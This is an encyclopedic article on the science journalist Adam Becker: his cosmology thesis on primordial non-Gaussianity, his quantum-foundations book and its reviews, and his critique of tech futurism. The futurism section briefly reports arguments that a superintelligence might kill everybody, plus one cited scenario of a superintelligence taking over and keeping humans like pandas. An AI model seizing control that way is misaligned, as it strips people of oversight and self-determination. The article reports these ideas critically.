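# Adam Becker: from cosmology research to science journalism and criticism of tech futurism

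## Physics, philosophy and a doctorate in cosmology (to 2012)

Adam Becker (born 1984) is an American science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology. He wrote *What Is Real?* (2018), about the meaning of quantum physics, and *More Everything Forever* (2025), an attack on the future that technology billionaires want to build. He rejects both the promise of superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task) and the fear that it will exterminate humanity.

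### Cornell and the measurement problem

Becker described his education in Physics Forums' *Interview with Astrophysicist Adam Becker*, published when his first book came out. As a boy he read every book about space he could find, and he noticed that the explanations turned vague whenever quantum physics came up. He assumed that a proper course would clear this up, but the explanations became even vaguer at Cornell University.

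Becker was bothered that quantum theory has two rules. The Schrödinger equation describes how a system's wave function, the mathematical object that represents its range of possibilities, changes smoothly over time. When somebody measures the system, physicists drop that equation and use the Born rule, which gives the probability of each possible result. Becker wanted to know what counts as a measurement and why it should suspend the equation. Physicists call this the measurement problem, the question of why, when and how a range of possibilities gives one definite result.

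Some of Becker's professors were indifferent to his questions, and one told him, as an insult, to take them to the Philosophy Department. He did, and graduated in 2006 with a double major in philosophy and physics. A few physicists, including David Mermin at Cornell, took him seriously.

He moved to the University of Michigan for graduate school and took a master's degree in 2007. He kept finding there that philosophers of physics generally knew their physics, while most physicists knew no philosophy but made philosophical claims whenever they dismissed a question. His example is a student who asks what an electron does when nobody looks and is told that it is meaningless to talk about unobservable things. Becker traces that answer to logical positivism, an early twentieth-century doctrine that ties the meaning of a statement to observation and whose flaws philosophers of science know well.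 He thought this difference between the fields had to come from the history of quantum foundations, the study of what quantum theory implies about the world as distinct from how to calculate with it. He began reading that history as a side project during his doctorate, and the project later became *What Is Real?*.

Becker is the only source for this account, which he gave while promoting a book in which he makes the same complaint about physicists. His professors might remember the conversations differently.

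### A physics degree in computational cosmology

Becker's doctorate is in physics and had nothing to do with quantum measurement. Short biographies tend to get its subject slightly wrong. Hachette UK's author page, *Adam Becker*, for example, credits him with a "PhD in astrophysics". On his own website, Becker gives the field as computational cosmology and says he worked with the cosmologist Dragan Huterer in Michigan's Physics Department. He told Physics Forums that his background was in "statistical cosmology, not observational astronomy". The difference is small, and he also calls himself an astrophysicist, but it reflects his daily work, which was writing code to compare theories of the early universe with maps other people had made.

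The title of his 2012 thesis, *Is the Universe Normal?*, is a pun on the normal distribution, or bell curve. The thesis is about primordial non-Gaussianity, which is any departure of the early universe's variations in density from the bell-curve statistics that the simplest theories predict.

Those theories start from inflation, a burst of accelerated expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second. Inflation would have stretched microscopic quantum fluctuations into variations in density, and gravity later gathered the denser regions into galaxies. The evidence is in how galaxies cluster today and how the temperature of the cosmic microwave background varies across the sky, since no particles survive from that time. The background is light from about 380,000 years after the big bang, and its temperature differs from place to place by roughly one part in 100,000.

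In the simplest version of inflation, a single field rolls slowly down a gentle slope of energy. *Scale-Dependent Non-Gaussianity as a Generalization of the Local Model* (Becker, Huterer and Kadota, 2010) starts from this version's prediction that the ripples are very nearly Gaussian. Heights above and below the average are then equally common, and the product of the ripple heights at three points, averaged over many such triples, is zero. A clear non-zero result would count against the simplest theory, unless it came from later processes or faulty data.

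The usual way to describe such a departure is the local model:

$$\phi = \phi_G + f_{\rm NL}\left(\phi_G^2 - \langle \phi_G^2 \rangle\right)$$

Here $\phi$ is the primordial gravitational potential at a point in space, $\phi_G$ is a Gaussian version of it, the angle brackets denote an average over all space, and $f_{\rm NL}$ is a number that sets how far $\phi$ departs from $\phi_G$. A square is never negative, so a positive $f_{\rm NL}$ raises the peaks and makes the troughs shallower. Subtracting the average keeps the mean at zero. The model is "local" because the correction at each point depends only on $\phi_G$ at that point. With $\phi_G$ around one part in 100,000, an $f_{\rm NL}$ of 32 changes a typical ripple by only about 0.03%.

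### Letting the number vary with scale

Most earlier work had treated $f_{\rm NL}$ as a single constant for ripples of every length. Becker and colleagues thought this might be too simple, since the process that produced the ripples changed over time, and many models of inflation with several fields predict that $f_{\rm NL}$ depends on scale. They replaced the constant with a function $f_{\rm NL}(k)$, where $k$ is the wavenumber, which is larger for shorter ripples.

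They split the range of $k$ into 20 bins and forecast how well a future survey of galaxies over a quarter of the sky would measure such a function in each. Galaxies can reveal local non-Gaussianity because it changes how strongly clumps of dark matter cluster at the largest distances, an effect that Huterer and three co-authors had described in 2008. The expected errors for single bins were too large to be useful, about 600 for even the best bin once the others could vary as well. Certain weighted combinations of bins did much better, and the best of these had an expected error of 4.8. The calculation required inverting a 31-by-31 matrix, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic could not do reliably, so they used 128-bit precision.

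For comparison with theory a simpler form is easier to handle, a power law with two unknowns:

$$f_{\rm NL}(k) = f^{\ast}\left(\frac{k}{k_{\rm piv}}\right)^{n}$$

The pivot $k_{\rm piv}$ is a reference wavenumber, $f^{\ast}$ is the value of $f_{\rm NL}$ at that wavenumber, and the running $n$ sets how fast $f_{\rm NL}$ rises or falls with scale. If $n$ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary local model.

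If $f^{\ast} = 32$ and $n = 0.30$, then $f_{\rm NL}$ is $32 \times 10^{0.30}$, or about 64, at ten times the pivot wavenumber and about 16 at a tenth of it.

### The 2012 measurement

Both numbers in that example come from *First constraints on the running of non-Gaussianity* (Becker and Huterer, 2012), the paper for which cosmologists mostly cite Becker. Becker and Huterer used seven years of temperature maps from WMAP, a NASA satellite that observed the microwave background. They combined the maps from two frequency bands and kept detail down to about a quarter of a degree.

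The obvious difficulty is that $n$ sits in an exponent, where standard methods cannot estimate it directly. So they fixed $n$ at some value and estimated only $f^{\ast}$, which is much easier:

$$\hat f^{\ast} = \frac{S}{F}$$

$S$ measures how closely the three-point correlations in the real map match the pattern theory predicts for the chosen $n$. $F$ is the average value $S$ would have if $f^{\ast}$ were 1. Dividing $S$ by $F$ gives the estimate of $f^{\ast}$. They repeated this for other values of $n$ to get the likelihood of each pair of $f^{\ast}$ and $n$.

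Part of the sky is unusable, mainly because the Milky Way shines in front of it. Analysts mask that part, but the mask creates a false non-Gaussian signal. Becker and Huterer simulated 300 skies, applied the mask to them, and used averages over the simulations to correct $S$.

They also had to choose a pivot. They took the wavenumber at which errors in $f^{\ast}$ and errors in $n$ are uncorrelated, about 0.064 in the cosmologists' unit of $h$ per megaparsec. That corresponds to ripples some 450 million light-years long today. After averaging over all values of $f^{\ast}$ they found

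$$n = 0.30^{+1.9}_{-1.2}$$

at 95% confidence, fully consistent with no running at all.

The range runs from −0.9 to 2.2, so with $f^{\ast}$ held at 32, $f_{\rm NL}$ at ten times the pivot could be anything from 4 to about 5,000. The 32 was itself uncertain. It was WMAP's best estimate for a constant $f_{\rm NL}$, and its error of 21 put it only about one and a half error bars from zero.

The answer also depended on the prior, the assumption made about the parameters before looking at the data. A prior that treats all values of $f^{\ast}$ as equally likely at one pivot does not do so at another. Becker and Huterer tried several priors, showed the result for a second one alongside their main one, and explained that they had chosen the main one because it was closest to common practice. This was a reasonable way to handle weak data, and they did not overstate the slight preference for a positive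 $n$.

### What Planck and later surveys found

Becker and Huterer expected new data to improve their limit about tenfold. The expectation came from a companion paper of the previous month. Becker, Huterer and Kadota (2012), in *Constraining Scale-Dependent Non-Gaussianity with Future Large-Scale Structure and the CMB*, predicted that the European satellite Planck would measure $n$ to within 0.29, and that Planck together with a proposed galaxy survey named BigBOSS would reach 0.078. (They also used the paper to correct their formula of 2010 for galaxy clustering, which lacked a term that other researchers had since pointed out.)

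Those predictions assumed a true $f_{\rm NL}$ of 30. The paper also covers a true value of zero, for which the expected error on $n$ is infinite because there is no non-Gaussianity to vary with scale.

The real universe turned out to be close to that second case. *Planck 2015 results. XVII. Constraints on primordial non-Gaussianity* (2015) gives Planck's first result, from 2013, as $2.7 \pm 5.8$. A value of 32 is about five error bars away from that, so the hint in the WMAP data had disappeared within a year of Becker's doctorate.

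Planck's final analysis tightened this to $-0.9 \pm 5.1$, with an error close to the 4.4 that Becker, Huterer and Kadota had forecast. Akrami, Arroja and colleagues (2019), in *Planck 2018 results. IX. Constraints on primordial non-Gaussianity*, carried out Planck's first search for running and found no evidence of it. They credit Becker and Huterer with the first limits on the running of the local model and with the estimation procedure, which they reused. But they caution that any choice of pivot tends to favour particular values of $n$ when the data show no clear signal, and they therefore supplemented the 2012 approach with two methods that do not depend on the pivot.

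Since then the search has moved towards galaxies, because Planck has extracted most of the information the microwave background holds on this question. BigBOSS became the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), in Arizona. Chudaykin, Ivanov and Philcox (2025), in *Reanalyzing DESI DR1*, obtained $-0.1 \pm 7.4$ from its first public data and $-0.0 \pm 4.1$ after adding microwave background data, the tightest limit so far.

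Results from galaxies carry an extra uncertainty because they depend on how strongly a given type of galaxy or quasar responds to non-Gaussianity, which clustering alone cannot determine. Fondi, Verde and colleagues (2026), in *Assembly bias and local Primordial non-Gaussianity from DESI DR1 Quasars*, took the response from simulations and got $-3.3 \pm 9.2$. Another analysis of the same survey, *Measuring local primordial non-Gaussianity from the clustering of DESI DR1 LRGs* (2026), gave $-3 \pm 12$. All these values are consistent with zero.

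The question behind the thesis remains open. A firm detection of local non-Gaussianity would rule out all single-field models of inflation, but the interesting threshold is an $f_{\rm NL}$ of about 1, several times smaller than anyone can yet detect. NASA's SPHEREx telescope should reach that threshold, according to the projection in *Informative Priors on Primordial Non-Gaussianity Bias $b_{\phi}$ From Galaxy Formation* (2026). Becker's method outlasted his value for $n$, which is now of historical interest.

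### What the training covers

Becker left research after his doctorate, so these papers are a fair sample of his technical expertise, which is strongest in statistics. He has worked with an exponent that the data barely constrained, and has seen how much extrapolations from it can vary and how much a prior matters when there is little evidence. This experience is useful for judging long-range forecasts of any kind. He has also worked with simulations and knows how a computer can return a wrong answer, and his physics degree equips him to check claims about energy, heat, radiation and interstellar distances.

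Becker's papers with Huterer and Kadota contain no machine learning, and he finished his doctorate in 2012, just as neural networks were starting to win the contests that led to today's AI. His training did not teach him what a large language model can learn to do or how one will behave after training. On those questions he is a reporter with a good scientific education, and his claims need support from people who build and study these systems.

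## Science writing and "What Is Real?" (2012 to 2020)

Becker moved from cosmology into journalism partly through programming. His website lists an internship at the magazine *New Scientist*, where he designed and coded several interactive features. According to his speaker biography for the Metascience 2019 conference, he also worked in the Labs division of the Public Library of Science (PLOS), which publishes free-to-read scientific journals.

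At PLOS he was a lead developer of Rich Citations, a format that stores more about a scientific reference than the fact that one paper cites another. According to Becker's announcement, which Price (2014) quotes at length in *Rich Citations*, the format also records where in the paper the citation appears, how often and in what context, whether the two papers share an author, and whether the cited work has since been corrected or retracted. By October 2014 the database held about 10,000 articles. Becker hoped to extend it to all scientific literature, so that researchers could trace the history of an idea and see which results depend on which. He has a similar interest in his first book, where two of the turning points are works that physicists cited as authorities without reading them closely.

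He also wrote for the BBC, including a 2015 article on why time never runs backwards, and recorded a series of animated videos. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which supports popular science books, gave him a grant in 2016. Basic Books published *What Is Real?* in March 2018.

Becker interviewed more than forty people for the book, he said in a Reddit question session (Becker 2018, *Science AMA Series*). He relied heavily on Olival Freire's scholarly study *The Quantum Dissidents* for the history, and told Budrikis, in *Interactions*, that without it his book would have taken years more research.

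### The case against Copenhagen

The book starts from the measurement problem, the puzzle over quantum theory's two rules that had bothered Becker at Cornell. The usual answer is the Copenhagen interpretation, a loose group of views associated with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. Becker argues that these views contradict each other and that none of them solves the problem. He went through them one at a time on Reddit.

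| Version of Copenhagen | Becker's objection |
| --- | --- |
| Large objects do not obey the Schrödinger equation, and a measurement happens when a large object meets a small one | Experiments do not support a size limit, and almost nobody believes in one now |
| Measurement differs from every other physical process | "Measurement" remains undefined |
| Nothing is real until somebody measures it | Measuring devices somehow stay real without anybody measuring them |
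| The mathematics already contains the answer | The mathematics does not determine when to switch rules |
| The theory only predicts results, and questions about unobserved things are meaningless | This relies on an outdated philosophy, and the theory's success would be a miracle if nothing in the world resembled it |
| Something lies behind the results, but humans cannot understand it | The rules are contradictory, which is worse than strange, and other interpretations do describe such a world |

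The evidence on size is good. *Make Physics Real Again* (2019), David Guaspari's long review of the book in The New Atlantis, notes that physicists have seen wave-like interference in molecules of several hundred atoms, with millions of times the mass of an electron. But the complaint about contradictions is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who holds one version of the Copenhagen interpretation does not have to defend the other five.

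Becker has no favourite among the alternatives. In pilot-wave theory, particles always have positions and a wave guides them. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses, and every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. He told Budrikis that pilot-wave theory is coherent but may not extend to quantum field theory, which particle physics depends on. Many-worlds can handle field theory, but its coherence is in dispute.

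### Einstein's objection and von Neumann's proof

Becker rejects as a myth the familiar story that an ageing Einstein could not accept that nature is random and lost the debate to Bohr. He told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2018) that Einstein had two main worries about quantum mechanics, neither of which was randomness. Einstein wanted physics to describe a world that exists whether or not anyone observes it, and he wanted that world to be local, meaning that an event in one place cannot instantly affect something far away.

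Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen combined the two in 1935, in the EPR argument. Quantum theory allows entangled pairs of particles, whose measurement results match however far apart the particles are. If an experimenter measures one particle, she can predict with certainty what the same measurement would show on the other. Either her measurement instantly affected the distant particle or, as Einstein believed, that particle had its value all along and quantum theory, which leaves the value out, is incomplete.

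Becker got this argument wrong in the early printings. He had experimenters measure position on one particle and momentum on the other, whereas the original argument needs measurements on only one of them, as Fuchs (2018) pointed out in *Copenhagen Interpretation Delenda Est?*. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, and David Mermin, who had taught Becker at Cornell, told him about the mistake, and he corrected it in the fourth printing. The mistake was embarrassing in a book that accuses Bohr of missing Einstein's point, but the corrected argument supports Becker's reading of Einstein just as well.

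Bohr published a reply that few people could follow. When Becker first read it as a student, he asked his professor for a better translation from the Danish and learned that Bohr had written it in English. He told this story in Carroll's 2019 podcast episode *Adam Becker on the Curious History of Quantum Mechanics*, and added that the reply was useful just because it existed, since physicists could point to it and move on.

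He tells a similar story about a proof that the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. Most physicists thought it ruled out hidden variables, properties that particles have but quantum theory omits. Von Neumann had assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average must be the sum of theirs, even among particles with identical hidden variables. Quantum averages do add this way, but individual values need not. For example, an electron's spin is always measured as +1 or −1 along any direction. Quantum theory represents the spin along the diagonal between two perpendicular directions as the sum of those two spins divided by √2. If individual values had to add in the same way, the diagonal result would be 0 or about ±1.41, which no experiment ever shows, so the assumption by itself excludes hidden variables.

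The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann spotted the weak step in von Neumann's proof in the 1930s, but physicists took no notice. The New Atlantis notes that physicists still disagree about whether von Neumann made an error or his readers concluded too much from the proof. Becker's historical claim holds up either way, because physicists did use the proof to dismiss theories that it could not rule out.

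### What happened to the dissenters

David Bohm produced such a theory in 1952 by completing an idea that Louis de Broglie had dropped in the 1920s. His version of pilot-wave theory has hidden variables and makes the same predictions as ordinary non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Physicists ridiculed it at first and then forgot it. By 1952 Bohm had lost his post at Princeton. He had briefly been a communist as a student, and he was tried for contempt of Congress after refusing to answer questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee. He was acquitted but spent the rest of his career abroad, in Brazil, Israel and England.

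As a graduate student at Princeton in the 1950s, Hugh Everett proposed what became the many-worlds interpretation. His adviser, John Wheeler, wanted to stay on good terms with Bohr and had Everett rewrite his thesis. Everett left academic physics for defence research, and his idea attracted little interest for over a decade.

John Bell had a successful career in particle physics at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, and worked on quantum foundations on the side. He advised people without tenure to stay away from the subject.

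These three careers are mixed evidence for Becker's claim that asking about the meaning of quantum theory could ruin a physicist's career. Bohm lost his job because of politics, and Bell was never in danger. Dieter Zeh is a stronger case. In 1970 he began the study of decoherence, the process by which contact with its surroundings hides an object's quantum behaviour. Léon Rosenfeld, Bohr's closest ally, lobbied against him. Zeh had tenure, but his career stalled and his students could not find jobs. John Clauser, who ran the first test of Bell's theorem, also struggled to find work, although physics jobs were scarce for everybody in the 1970s. He shared a Nobel Prize for these experiments in 2022. Becker chose his cases because they were interesting, so they show that the danger was real but not how common it was.

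Becker attributes the neglect of questions about what quantum theory means to funding and class sizes as well as hostility. American funding for basic research in the physical sciences had grown twenty-five-fold by 1954, and 98% of it came from military or defence-related agencies, which wanted applications. Classes also grew. The historian David Kaiser compared physics courses and textbooks of the period and found that larger classes spent less time on what the theory meant. It would be much easier to teach a lecture hall full of future engineers to solve equations than to teach them the measurement problem.

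### Bell's theorem

In 1964, Bell proved that Einstein's solution, in which each particle carries its results from the start, could not work. Clauser, Abner Shimony and two colleagues published the version of the proof with the simplest numbers in 1969.

A source sends the two photons of an entangled pair to distant stations. At the first station an experimenter sets a polarising filter to one of two angles, $a$ or $a'$. At the second, the choice is between $b$ and $b'$. A photon that passes its filter counts as +1 and one that does not counts as −1. For each combination of angles, the experimenters multiply the two results of every pair and take the average, $E$. They then calculate

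$$S = E(a,b) + E(a,b') + E(a',b) - E(a',b')$$

Suppose that each photon carries a fixed answer for both of its possible angles, and that nothing done at one station affects the other. Every pair then has four numbers, $A$, $A'$, $B$ and $B'$, each equal to +1 or −1, and its contribution to $S$ is

$$A(B + B') + A'(B - B')$$

If $B$ and $B'$ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is 2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes 2 or −2, so the average must lie between −2 and 2, even if the photons carry random instructions.

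Quantum theory predicts that $E$ is the cosine of twice the angle between the filters. With $a$ at 0°, $a'$ at 45°, $b$ at 22.5° and $b'$ at −22.5°, the filters are 22.5° apart in each of the first three combinations, which gives 0.707. In the last combination they are 67.5° apart, which gives −0.707. Subtracting that last value adds 0.707, so $S$ is four times 0.707, or about 2.83.

Clauser and Stuart Freedman published the first test in 1972, and their results agreed with quantum theory. In 1982 Alain Aspect and colleagues changed the settings while the photons were in flight, which left no time for a signal at the speed of light to pass between the stations. Their results also agreed with quantum theory. Nobody can use the effect to send a message, because the results at each station, taken alone, are random.

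The theorem does not rule out all hidden variables, though many physicists thought it did. Bohm's theory is a counterexample because it has hidden variables and gives the quantum value of 2.83, but it is explicitly non-local.

### Does the theorem assume realism?

Becker objects to textbooks' frequent summary of the experiments as a defeat for "local realism", because it suggests that a physicist could give up realism and keep locality. He told Physics Forums that "realism is irrelevant to the theorem".

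His reasoning depends on the EPR argument as its first step. If nothing travels between the stations and the results still match perfectly at equal angles, the photons must have carried predetermined results with them. Bell's calculation shows that predetermined results and locality together cannot produce 2.83, so locality must be false. On this account, giving up predetermined results does not save locality, because locality implies them. A letter in Physics Today's *Interpretations of quantum mechanics* makes the same point against the physicist Robert Griffiths, arguing that he leaves out the EPR step.

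The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle took the opposite view. They wrote that the trouble with Einstein's local realism "is not the locality but the realism". In their approach, quantum theory gives probabilities to alternative histories of the world, but one may not treat all the alternatives as real at once. Fuchs, who helped develop QBism, rejects the EPR step for another reason. In QBism, a quantum state expresses a person's degrees of belief, so being certain about a distant result does not mean that anything there already fixes it. Supporters of many-worlds deny that a measurement has only one result. One can also avoid the conclusion by supposing that the choice of filter angles is correlated with what the photons carry, though few physicists like that idea.

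Becker is right if "realism" means, as it does in many textbooks, that particles have their values before anyone measures them. But the argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result that is a fact for everybody, and he is wrong if "realism" includes that assumption. Some serious interpretations reject it. The book is more careful on this point than the interview. Becker told Carroll that the book says Bell's theorem leaves a choice between spooky action at a distance and "something even weirder".

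### Reviews and replies

In *Quantum foundations still not cemented*, a review for Physics Today, the philosopher of physics David Wallace (2018) called the book "a superb contribution" and accepted its three main claims: that Copenhagen is incoherent, that people misused von Neumann's proof, and that questioning the foundations could endanger a career. But he objected to the conclusion, where Becker warns of a philosophical crisis. Becker describes a field that moved from a confused account of measurement to decoherence, which explains when physicists can safely treat an object as classical. Wallace considers this enormous progress, even if many physicists have not noticed that decoherence leads to many worlds.

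Wallace supports many-worlds, so the field has been moving his way, and someone who prefers pilot waves would be less pleased with that trend. But Wallace's point about the tension in the book is fair. Becker partly conceded it to Budrikis in 2018, when he said that physicists had been drifting away from Copenhagen for forty years, mostly towards many-worlds. He would have liked a wider range of options, and more discussion of them in introductory courses.

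The most damaging review came from Fuchs, who defends Bohr. Becker bases much of his account of Copenhagen on the line "There is no quantum world", which he presents as Bohr's but attributes in the endnotes to Bohr's assistant Aage Petersen, who was recalling Bohr's views after Bohr's death. Fuchs found only five collections of writings by the Copenhagen physicists in the book's 206-item bibliography. He also disputes Becker's link between Copenhagen and positivism, quoting Werner Heisenberg's statement that the interpretation "is in no way positivistic".

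Becker addressed the last point in his endnotes, where he wrote that scholars disagree about whether Bohr was a positivist, but that this matters less to the history than other physicists' use of positivist arguments to defend Copenhagen in Bohr's name. That is a reasonable position for a historian, but it belonged in the main text. He was less convincing in 2019, when he told Carroll that he had never ascribed any position to Bohr and that nobody knows what Bohr's position was. But in the Reddit session he had said that Bohr's way of thinking seemed to deny a real external world.

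Later scholarship has not settled the matter. The essay *How can it be like that?* (2023) compares Becker's book with Freire's and also notes how often Becker relies on the "no quantum world" quotation. *How Bohr's Copenhagen interpretation is realist and solves the measurement problem* (2023) argues that Bohr was a realist and that physicists wrongly credit him with the collapse of the wave function, which comes from Paul Dirac and von Neumann. However, the paper adds two new postulates to make Bohr's view fully coherent, which somewhat supports Becker's complaint that Bohr did not make it coherent himself.

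Other critics thought Becker had understated the differences between the Copenhagen physicists. In a review for *Science*, quoted by a commenter in Physics Forums' *Interview with Astrophysicist*, Mélanie Frappier warned against straw men and said that Becker ends up treating Copenhagen as a single inconsistent doctrine. A press reviewer excerpted on Book Marks' *What Is Real?* page called the book "frankly partisan" and better regarded as journalism than as history, but meant this kindly.

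The Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow rejected the book's whole project in *Not So Real* (2018), published in Inference, a magazine Becker later reported on. Glashow accused Becker of alleging a conspiracy to impose the Copenhagen interpretation on students, although Becker says in the book that there was no organised effort. Glashow's main argument is that a detector inside Schrödinger's box would register whether the atom had decayed, so there is never a superposition to collapse. This does not answer Becker's question of why a detector, which is also made of atoms, should count as a measuring device. Glashow correctly points out that Becker uses "Shut up and calculate" for the attitude of physicists in the early 1970s, although Mermin coined the phrase in 1989.

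### Berkeley and Irvine

After the book came out, Becker became a visiting scholar in the Office for History of Science and Technology at the University of California, Berkeley. He probably started in 2018, and his Metascience biography listed the position as current in 2019. In 2020 he moved to a similar visiting post at UC Irvine, whose philosophers of science work in the same department as its logicians.

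## "More Everything Forever" and its case against tech futurism (2019 to 2025)

Becker's turn towards technology billionaires began in 2018, when Inference, the magazine that later ran Glashow's hostile review of *What Is Real?*, offered him up to $4,000 for an essay. He had never heard of the magazine, and when he looked it up he found articles attacking evolution and climate science among pieces by respected scientists. He then spent about five months investigating it, as he wrote in *Exposé on pseudoscience publication secretly funded by Peter Thiel*, under his username freelanceastro (2019).

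In *Junk Science or the Real Thing?* (January 2019), an article for the science magazine Undark, Becker used tax returns to trace the funding of the journal Inference. Its entire budget for its first three years, $1.7 million, came from Auzen LLC. The people who ran that company also ran Auzen Corporation, whose sole director was Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal. Becker found no sign that Thiel was directly involved in the editing, and he reported that about 90% of the articles appeared to be accurate.

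Glashow and the editors replied in Inference's *A Statement* that their funder had no say in editorial decisions, and that Becker objected to only two of their 151 essays. Becker's estimate would put the number nearer 15, and he had named and criticised at least one more, by the physiologist J. Scott Turner. Turner complained below the article that nobody had contacted him for comment, and said he rejects Darwinism but accepts evolution.

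Becker had called it odd that the magazine first courted him and then panned his book after learning of his investigation. The editors answered that they had commissioned the review in spring 2018, well before they knew of him. Their claim not to have known of him then is hard to reconcile with their invitation, which had been in his inbox for months by that summer. But if the spring date is right, they cannot have commissioned the review in revenge for an investigation he started in September.

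Becker next criticized Stephen Wolfram, a physicist whose company makes the mathematics software Mathematica. In April 2020 Wolfram announced that he might have a path to a fundamental theory of physics. In his model the universe is a network of points that grows as simple computational rules act on it. A month later, Becker reported physicists' reactions in the Scientific American article *Physicists Criticize Stephen Wolfram’s ‘Theory of Everything’*. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computer scientist, called the approach "infinitely flexible" because Wolfram could add any known result to it. Daniel Harlow of MIT saw no prospect of it matching existing theories, some of whose predictions experiments have confirmed to one part in ten billion. Wolfram replied that he had already reproduced relativity and the core of quantum mechanics, and that anonymous peer review is corrupt. Becker also faulted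 the press for its love of lone geniuses who overturn a science from outside.

### From scientific errors to a philosophy

Becker grew up assuming that humanity's future was in space, and dropped the idea as he learned more. For years he thought the Silicon Valley subcultures he now writes about were "mostly harmless". He told an audience at Harvard that he changed his mind when he saw people taking them seriously, according to *Know how those tech moguls want us to go to Mars?* in the Harvard Gazette.

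Becker described his method on StarTalk's *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*. He read what technology executives and their defenders had written, checked the claims he had the training to check, and interviewed specialists about the rest. He also tried to explain why people want these futures. He told Riley, in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, that the people he writes about have religious hopes and present them as science because science has authority. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that money is also involved, because the billionaires have found a philosophy that lets them believe their own interests match humanity's. The book therefore covers that philosophy as well as their errors.

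"More Everything Forever" criticises tech futurism, the belief, common among technology leaders, that AI, space settlement and life extension will and should shape humanity's future. Many tech futurists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever a human mind can, to lead quickly to a superintelligence far more intelligent than any human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of the singularity, a predicted point at which self-improving technology changes the world beyond recognition, and expects it in about 2045. The rationalists, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong, developed many of the arguments that a superintelligence might kill everybody.

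Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, credits it to Toby Ord and William MacAskill at Oxford and notes that it originally focused on global poverty and factory farming. The movement gave rise to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

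Longtermists worry especially about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example without extinction, in which a superintelligence takes over and preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas.

These groups overlap but disagree about a great deal. Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence, which Yudkowsky dreads, while plenty of effective altruists give to malaria charities and have no strong view about it. Becker treats the groups together because they share ideas and admirers. Elon Musk, for instance, called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", as quoted in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*.

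### The reporting

In Oxford, Becker visited Trajan House, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Del Río Rodríguez (2025), in a critical summary also titled *More Everything Forever*, reports that Becker found something between an academic centre and a start-up, with a vegan cafeteria and a gym. Becker interviewed Ord and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, who wore a medallion for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He did not interview MacAskill. Yudkowsky told Becker that humanity should aim for everyone to live in a mansion with robot servants.

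Becker told the technology executives he approached that the book would be critical, and almost all of them refused to be interviewed. A couple nearly agreed, then changed their minds. He therefore had to infer their views from what they had said elsewhere, which matters most for his claims about their motives.

Becker also held two fellowships in these years. The Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes 2024 CSSS Journalism Fellows* (2024) lists him as one of two journalists at its summer school on complex systems, from 9 June to 12 July 2024. He attended as a full student, but the summer school probably came too late to change the book much. He was also a science communicator in residence at Berkeley's Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. He gives no date for the residency, but the order of the list on his website suggests it came between his Irvine post in 2020 and Santa Fe.

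### The end of growth

The book's main arguments are of different kinds, and evidence that would settle one may have no bearing on another.

| Subject | Kind of claim | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth | Empirical | The visions need endless exponential growth, and such growth always exhausts something | They cannot come true as described |
| Intelligence | Empirical | A singularity needs a single quantity that an AI can keep raising, and intelligence is many abilities | There is no reason to expect one |
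| Brains | Empirical | Copying a mind requires knowing how a brain produces it, and nobody knows | Nobody can promise digital immortality |
| The far future | Empirical and moral | Longtermist sums depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate | They should not outweigh present needs |
| Mars | Empirical | A badly damaged Earth would still be far easier to live on | Mars is no refuge |
| Climate | Empirical and moral | The obstacles are mostly political, and futurism distracts from them | Attention should return to the present |
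| Power | Motive | The visions excuse their owners' wealth and control | The owners have reasons other than evidence to believe them |

Becker argues that expanding into space would only postpone the limits to growth. He quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who has warned that staying on Earth would mean "population control combined with energy rationing", a line a sympathetic reviewer repeats in *Extrapolating to Infinity (and Beyond)*. By Becker's figure, if energy use keeps growing, in 3,700 years it will equal the output of every star in the observable universe.

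The time $t$ in years depends on three numbers:

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(P_{\rm stars}/P_{\rm now})}{\log_{10}(1+r)}$$

Humanity now uses energy at a rate $P_{\rm now}$ of about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts. The sun emits $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, so $10^{23}$ stars like it, a mid-range estimate for the observable universe, would emit a total $P_{\rm stars}$ of $3.8 \times 10^{49}$ watts. That is about $1.9 \times 10^{36}$ times $P_{\rm now}$.

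At a growth rate $r$ of 2.3% a year, energy use grows roughly tenfold each century and the formula gives about 3,670 years, so Becker's figure of 3,700 is right for that rate. But he told Hendrix that energy use had grown by about 3% a year for the last few centuries, and at 3% the formula gives only about 2,800 years. He seems to have used a rounder growth rate in conversation than the one used to calculate the 3,700 years.

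The discrepancy hardly matters, because exponential growth makes the result insensitive to most of the inputs. Ten times as many stars would add only a century at 2.3% growth. Growth of 1% a year would reach the same point in about 8,400 years. In practice, the limit would arrive much sooner than any of these dates, because nobody can travel more than 3,700 light-years in 3,700 years, and the Milky Way alone is some 100,000 light-years across.

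One weak point in Becker's argument is the step from economic growth to growth in energy use. He told Hendrix that the two generally go together, but a StarTalk host objected that computers do far more work per unit of energy than they used to. Greater efficiency can allow much more growth from the same supply of energy, but not indefinitely.

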